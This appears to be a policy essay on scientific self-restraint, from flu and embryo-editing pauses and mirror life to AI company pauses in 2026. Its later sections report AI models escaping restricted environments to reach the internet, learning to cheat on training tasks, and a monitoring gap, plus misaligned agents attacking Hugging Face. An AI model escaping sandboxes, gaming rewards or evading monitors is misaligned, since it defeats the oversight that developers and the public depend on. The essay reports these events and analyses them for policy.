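In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of its confirmed human patients. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, and no laboratory publicly broke the agreement. The two studies came out in full during the pause because the advisory board changed its mind after seeing revised versions. Fouchier first had to get an export license from the Dutch government, which he did under protest. In January 2013, the researchers announced that work could resume in countries that had settled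 their rules.

The next pause came from the US government. In the summer of 2014, its laboratories had several accidents, including one in which a sample of ordinary flu turned out to contain H5N1. That October, the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten continue. The government asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and replaced it with case-by-case review, and Fouchier and Kawaoka later received permission to resume their work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding until officials had written a stricter policy.

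The researchers' own pause held partly because few laboratories had the equipment and everyone expected it to be short. The government's pause lasted three times as long, but it needed exceptions and did not bind privately funded research or foreign governments.

### He Jiankui and edited embryos

By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it much easier to change genes in human embryos, and such changes can pass to later generations. Berg helped organize a meeting about this, modeled on Asilomar. At a larger summit in Washington that December, the organizers declared that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

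In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos in which he had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. None of the usual checks had stopped him. He was on unpaid leave from his university. According to Chinese investigators, he had raised the money himself and someone had forged the ethics approval. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had told him not to go ahead, but none had spoken out publicly.

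Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. His university dismissed him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos, but they carried no specific penalty, so the court convicted him of practicing medicine illegally. In 2021, a new law made implanting edited embryos a crime.

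The norm held, at least for a while, and nobody announced another such birth in the years right after his conviction. His experiment had put three children at risk (the third was born in 2019), but it gave other scientists little they could use, and most of them still thought it wrong. Private investors may be a bigger threat to the norm than he was. In 2025 the American company Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. It said it would not start a pregnancy until research showed that the editing was safe, but the company will help judge whether it is.

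### Mirror life

The newest norm concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but living things use almost entirely one form. A mirror bacterium would use the other. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria might also be unable to infect it.

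In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. One signatory, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work toward a mirror cell. The synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" considered making one a very bad idea.

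The norm has so far required little sacrifice from scientists. The group thought mirror life was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates 10 to 30 years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts tried to control them and gave their owners an advantage. Mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits that mirror molecules would not. That makes restraint easier, but it also means nobody has yet had to turn down a large reward.

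Scientists disagree more about where to stop. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and few people want to ban them. But a mirror ribosome, the structure in a cell that assembles proteins, could mass-produce such drugs and would also be a large step toward a living mirror cell. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the near-agreement among scientists suggests. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that research should stop well short of the danger, even if some useful science is lost, because terrorists could not make a mirror organism unless legitimate laboratories had first worked out most of the steps.

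The danger is also unproven. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British science advisers say a mirror bacterium might evade immune systems but also have more trouble infecting ordinary cells. Nobody can test this directly without making one. A scientist who finds the warnings exaggerated could therefore break the norm in good faith, and the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says some may try. Homeland Security News Wire's article of the same title, which reprints the report's findings, adds that some laboratories have already stated the goal of building a mirror cell. The report recommends starting on laws and treaties now because they take so long.

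### When norms have held

A small field makes restraint easier, but it isn't enough. In March 1939, only the groups in New York and Paris were doing the decisive neutron experiments, and they still failed to agree on restraint. They had no common funder, they were competing for credit, and neither was sure what the other would do. There were more genetic engineers in 1974, but many relied on NIH funding, and they could see one another complying.

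Those who kept the norm also gave up little. A biologist loses almost nothing from a seven-month delay if every rival waits too. The flu researchers waited a year, then resumed the same experiments. None of these cases shows scientists refusing a very profitable line of work for decades, and the mirror life case is too recent to show it. Some successful restraint may have gone unrecorded, though, as with the abandoned technologies that Maas lists.

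In most of the successful cases, government rules or the prospect of them backed up the scientists' restraint. Congress was watching Asilomar, the NIH made its recommendations binding on anyone who took its grants, and governments wrote new rules while the flu researchers waited. Breit's committee succeeded without a law, but in an emergency, as German troops were overrunning France. Without a law or an emergency, scientists can persuade most people to follow a norm, but they can't stop someone who has money and doesn't care about reputation.

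### Why one defector can be enough

A norm of restraint can fail even if nobody is selfish. Suppose several scientists could each publish a dangerous method, and each will do so only if they think it would be good for the world. They all make honest mistakes in judging this, some too optimistic and some too pessimistic. The most optimistic scientist may then publish the method even if all the others decide against it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

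Let V be the true value of publishing, which is negative if publishing does harm, and let N be the number of people who could do it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(−V) is the chance that a given person's error is too small to make a harmful act look good. The table measures V in units of the typical error and assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

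| People able to act | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 13% |

When V is −1, 84 percent of people correctly decide not to publish, but in a group of 20 somebody almost certainly will. Restraint is more likely to hold if the harm is obvious, as in the last column, or if few people can act. In reality, scientists' errors are not independent, because they read the same papers and talk to each other. This makes it less likely that one of them will publish when the rest would not, but they may all make the same mistake.

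Joliot-Curie fits the model fairly well, because he thought a bomb was far off and nuclear power was close, so publishing looked better to him than it did to Szilard. He Jiankui also claimed to be doing good. But the damage from a defection depends on what it lets others do. Once the French had published their neutron count, every physicist could use it, and no later agreement could undo that.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should be more cautious than their own judgment implies. In one version of their model, with four people able to act, each should go ahead only if the benefit seems larger than the typical error in such estimates, not whenever it seems above zero. The group could instead vote, and those who lost could still disagree but would not act. Voting is easier when everyone knows who the others are, as the flu researchers did.

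One objection to deferring to the majority is that progress often comes from people who ignored it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favor their principle, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against them partly on the basis of that concession. The objection is strongest for acts that others can correct later, and weaker for publishing a dangerous method, which they can't undo.

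Far more people could publish a forbidden AI algorithm than could carry out a frontier training run. If 30,000 researchers could each publish the algorithm, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding to, the chance that at least one would is 95 percent. A frontier training run needs a large team and a huge number of chips, so perhaps a few dozen organizations could attempt one. Controls on chips would reduce that number further and make a norm against such runs easier to maintain.

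## Voluntary restraint among AI researchers and companies

The norms that held in biology relied heavily on public grants, universities and journals. Frontier AI companies can do without all three because they pay for their own research, hire people away from universities and leave many of their results unpublished.

### What universities still influence

If every university refused to do frontier training, frontier AI development would hardly change. Companies built nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index. Their greater access to compute explains much of this share. In 2024 Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100 chips, which is large for a university. Running at 40 percent of their peak for five months, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a 300th of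 the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra.

Universities also train AI researchers, but most of those researchers then leave academia. In 2011, new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry and academia in about equal numbers. By 2022, 71 percent went to industry and 20 percent stayed in academia, according to the AI Index's 2024 edition. Professors could teach students that some research is unacceptable, but many of those students would then get job offers from companies that do it.

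Academic culture probably has the most influence over small experiments on algorithms, which universities can still afford. Limits on chips would not prevent many of these experiments, so a norm against publishing more efficient training methods could support a ban. The norm would not affect what companies discover themselves.

### Norms about publication

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth as large because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had already released their own copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce. Connor Leahy, a student in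 Munich, had also tried to copy GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to people at OpenAI. Keeping the model private would have required everyone able to copy it to make the same decision.

Withholding a frontier model is more effective today than it was in 2019, because students can't afford to copy one. In April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. But a developer can still use a withheld model to help build the next one.

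In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe the possible effects of their work on society, including harmful ones. The organizers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. A year later they replaced the statement with questions on a checklist. Authors wrote the statements after finishing their research, so the requirement came too late to stop an experiment.

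Companies have become more secretive, mostly for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, and cited competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back important papers on generative AI for six months. A company that withholds its research may slow down its competitors, but it continues the research itself. Outsiders also have less evidence of how close the company is to a dangerous model.

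OpenAI has published measurements of its progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It wants this kind of openness to become normal and thinks the law should require companies to track their progress publicly. It also intends to protect proprietary information, so it would still decide how much to reveal about its measurement methods.

### Open letters

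In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in March. No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, so the company could probably have kept to the letter's terms for a while with little disruption to its work, but it didn't promise to.

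Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for alignment research, but a weaker one to a pause that gives governments time to write laws and prepare inspections, which takes years however capable the models are.

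The institute organized a much shorter statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, among them the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Companies went on building more capable models. The statement may have made a ban seem more respectable by the time Sanders and Casar introduced their bill 11 months later, but the attack on Hugging Face, which happened in between, probably mattered more.

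"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter, asked the American government to support tools for slowing AI development. More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed it, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders. The letter did not bind any company, and signing it was much easier than refusing to work on the next model. But it made support for slowing down visible inside the industry, and within two months the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly endorsed pacing.

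### Amodei's September essay

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even one or two extra years for alignment research before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

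His plan begins with independent evaluators inside each company who would have nearly the same access as employees, much as bank regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators because it didn't need anyone else's consent.

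Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. The international part of the plan met immediate resistance. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

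Companies have only partly kept the promise about evaluators. According to the blogger Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they have let evaluators in but not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A firm with that much income at stake might hesitate to report a problem that could stop a training run.

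### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The table lists the main pauses of 2026, based on the companies' statements. Most affected reinforcement learning, the training that uses scored tasks.

| Company and time | What it stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | Anthropic repaired more than 10 percent of the tasks |
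| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Training resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The run restarted |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks | Most had resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Both resumed on October 1 |
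| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Training is due to begin in January |

OpenAI put its largest training run on hold but continued smaller ones, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also added monitoring that uses about 20 percent as much compute as the work it monitors. If total compute is fixed, this leaves about 17 percent less for that work, and this reduction continues after the pause ends.

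OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on September 1 that the large run had restarted, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. Two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra, which came from its largest training run so far.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws before it resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In an earlier review, METR and the safety organization Redwood Research found a weakness that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified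 this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra had been due for release in October. OpenAI soon released a more capable version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to customers instead.

Anthropic began slowing some work before the summer's incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview in February because the model was learning to cheat on its tasks. In April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes the company's summer pause as more limited than OpenAI's. Anthropic has resumed cybersecurity tests with outside partners, who must now follow stricter rules.

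The latest delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November. It may wait beyond January if its safety and security work isn't finished, but is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before it uses new models to help improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic has not yet tried on its own.

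### Pledges that companies can rewrite

OpenAI's slowdown followed its written safety framework, which required it to hold back Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had weakened its own policy in February 2026 by dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

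Anthropic had changed a pledge before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions before it had a model that needed the third. It reached the third level in May 2025 without publishing everything it had promised about the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did define which capabilities would trigger the fourth level, though without the detailed warning signs it had first promised.

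Anthropic paused some work within months of dropping its pledge, so a company may stop even if it hasn't promised to. But Anthropic paused after its models had broken into outside systems, and continuing unchanged could have led to more break-ins. A company would find it much harder to give up a profitable model that seemed safe enough to sell.

A company that plans to stop if AI development becomes dangerous must be able to recognize the danger. Anthropic admits that its tests before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely, but Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out.

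### Whether the pauses slowed the field

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, if every developer had stopped completely for 25 days, models would handle tasks about 13 percent shorter than they otherwise would have. A complete six-week halt would make them 20 percent shorter. The real effect must have been smaller, because each company acted alone and continued much of its research.

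OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models during its September pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, according to Reuters and 9to5Google. The two companies had presumably trained these models earlier, so the releases don't show that anyone sped up to take advantage of the pause.

OpenAI says its new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published an estimate of how long this delayed its models. Naam's data on the company's internal research tasks show slow growth from June to October, a period that includes both pauses. The pauses may have contributed, but a general slowdown would produce the same pattern. The public evidence suggests that parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work were delayed by some weeks, but it shows no measurable delay to frontier AI as a whole.

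### What employees can do

Employees have a lot of power over a company if enough of them act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. But they used this power to keep the company going under its old leadership, and many owned shares in it. Employees who walked out to stop a training run would lower the value of their own shares.

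Employee protests have also led companies to drop particular projects, though the work continued elsewhere. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

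Amodei describes a gentler kind of pressure, in which he asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This could spread better testing or security, which companies can adopt without giving up their main business. It would probably be much less effective at getting them to stop frontier training, since most people who apply to a frontier developer want to work on frontier AI.

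Whistleblowers could expose a company that secretly continued development during a promised pause. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped this condition in May 2024 after journalists reported it. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. It also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A pledge to pause would therefore have some legal force if a company put it in its framework, but the company could later revise the framework.

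### Whether frontier work could become shameful

Stigma restrained human cloning partly because few scientists admired the people who attempted it. Frontier AI work still brings prestige and very high pay. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A norm against building such systems is very unlikely to take hold while leading developers present them as their greatest achievement.

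Industry leaders now warn about the danger more openly, but they rarely promise to stop. Alexandr Wang, who co-authored the MAIM proposal and now leads AI work at Meta, wrote that a good future probably requires the whole industry to act differently. According to Common Dreams, Fithian objected that Wang had not offered to slow down Meta or asked the government to do so. If people admire executives for such warnings without expecting them to act, the warnings may even reduce the stigma of developing AI.

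Researchers might find it easier to establish a narrower norm, such as not letting AI systems design their successors without close human supervision. This norm would still allow most products, and colleagues could recognize a clear violation. But companies already use AI for much of their research, so they would have to agree on how much supervision is enough.

### Agreements between companies

Companies would risk less by slowing down together, because none would lose customers or staff to a rival that kept going. However, American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges in serious cases, and private parties can sue for three times their losses.

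A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to delay development. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that this fear could not justify suppressing competition. In 1969 the government accused the major American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. A joint delay in AI would also involve competitors limiting their own technical progress, though its aim would be to prevent harm, whereas the carmakers' alleged agreement prolonged it.

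Companies have more legal freedom to share safety research or adopt common tests than to agree to pause development. Each can also pause on its own and announce it, as OpenAI did. It would be riskier for companies to have an understanding that each will stay paused only if the others do, because a court could treat even an unwritten understanding as an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

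Critics see a risk that companies would use safety as an excuse to protect themselves from competition. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel and burden new companies with rules that only rich ones could follow. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently ahead and preparing to go public. A leader that pauses alone may lose its position, but it stays ahead if everyone slows down equally. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which weakens the objection about small competitors but not the objection that the rules would preserve the leaders' advantage.

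Anthropic's lobbying has added to the distrust. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI complained in a public post that the company had supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams (2026) describes the bill as an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, concludes that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he calls for mandatory licenses, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

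Congress could exempt a supervised slowdown from antitrust law and let an agency set its terms, so that companies don't write the rules for their own market. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the government organize voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust lawsuits. Officials used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. But the law is meant to help companies produce more for national defense. Using it to slow AI development would be new, and would need the support of an administration that opposes a slowdown.
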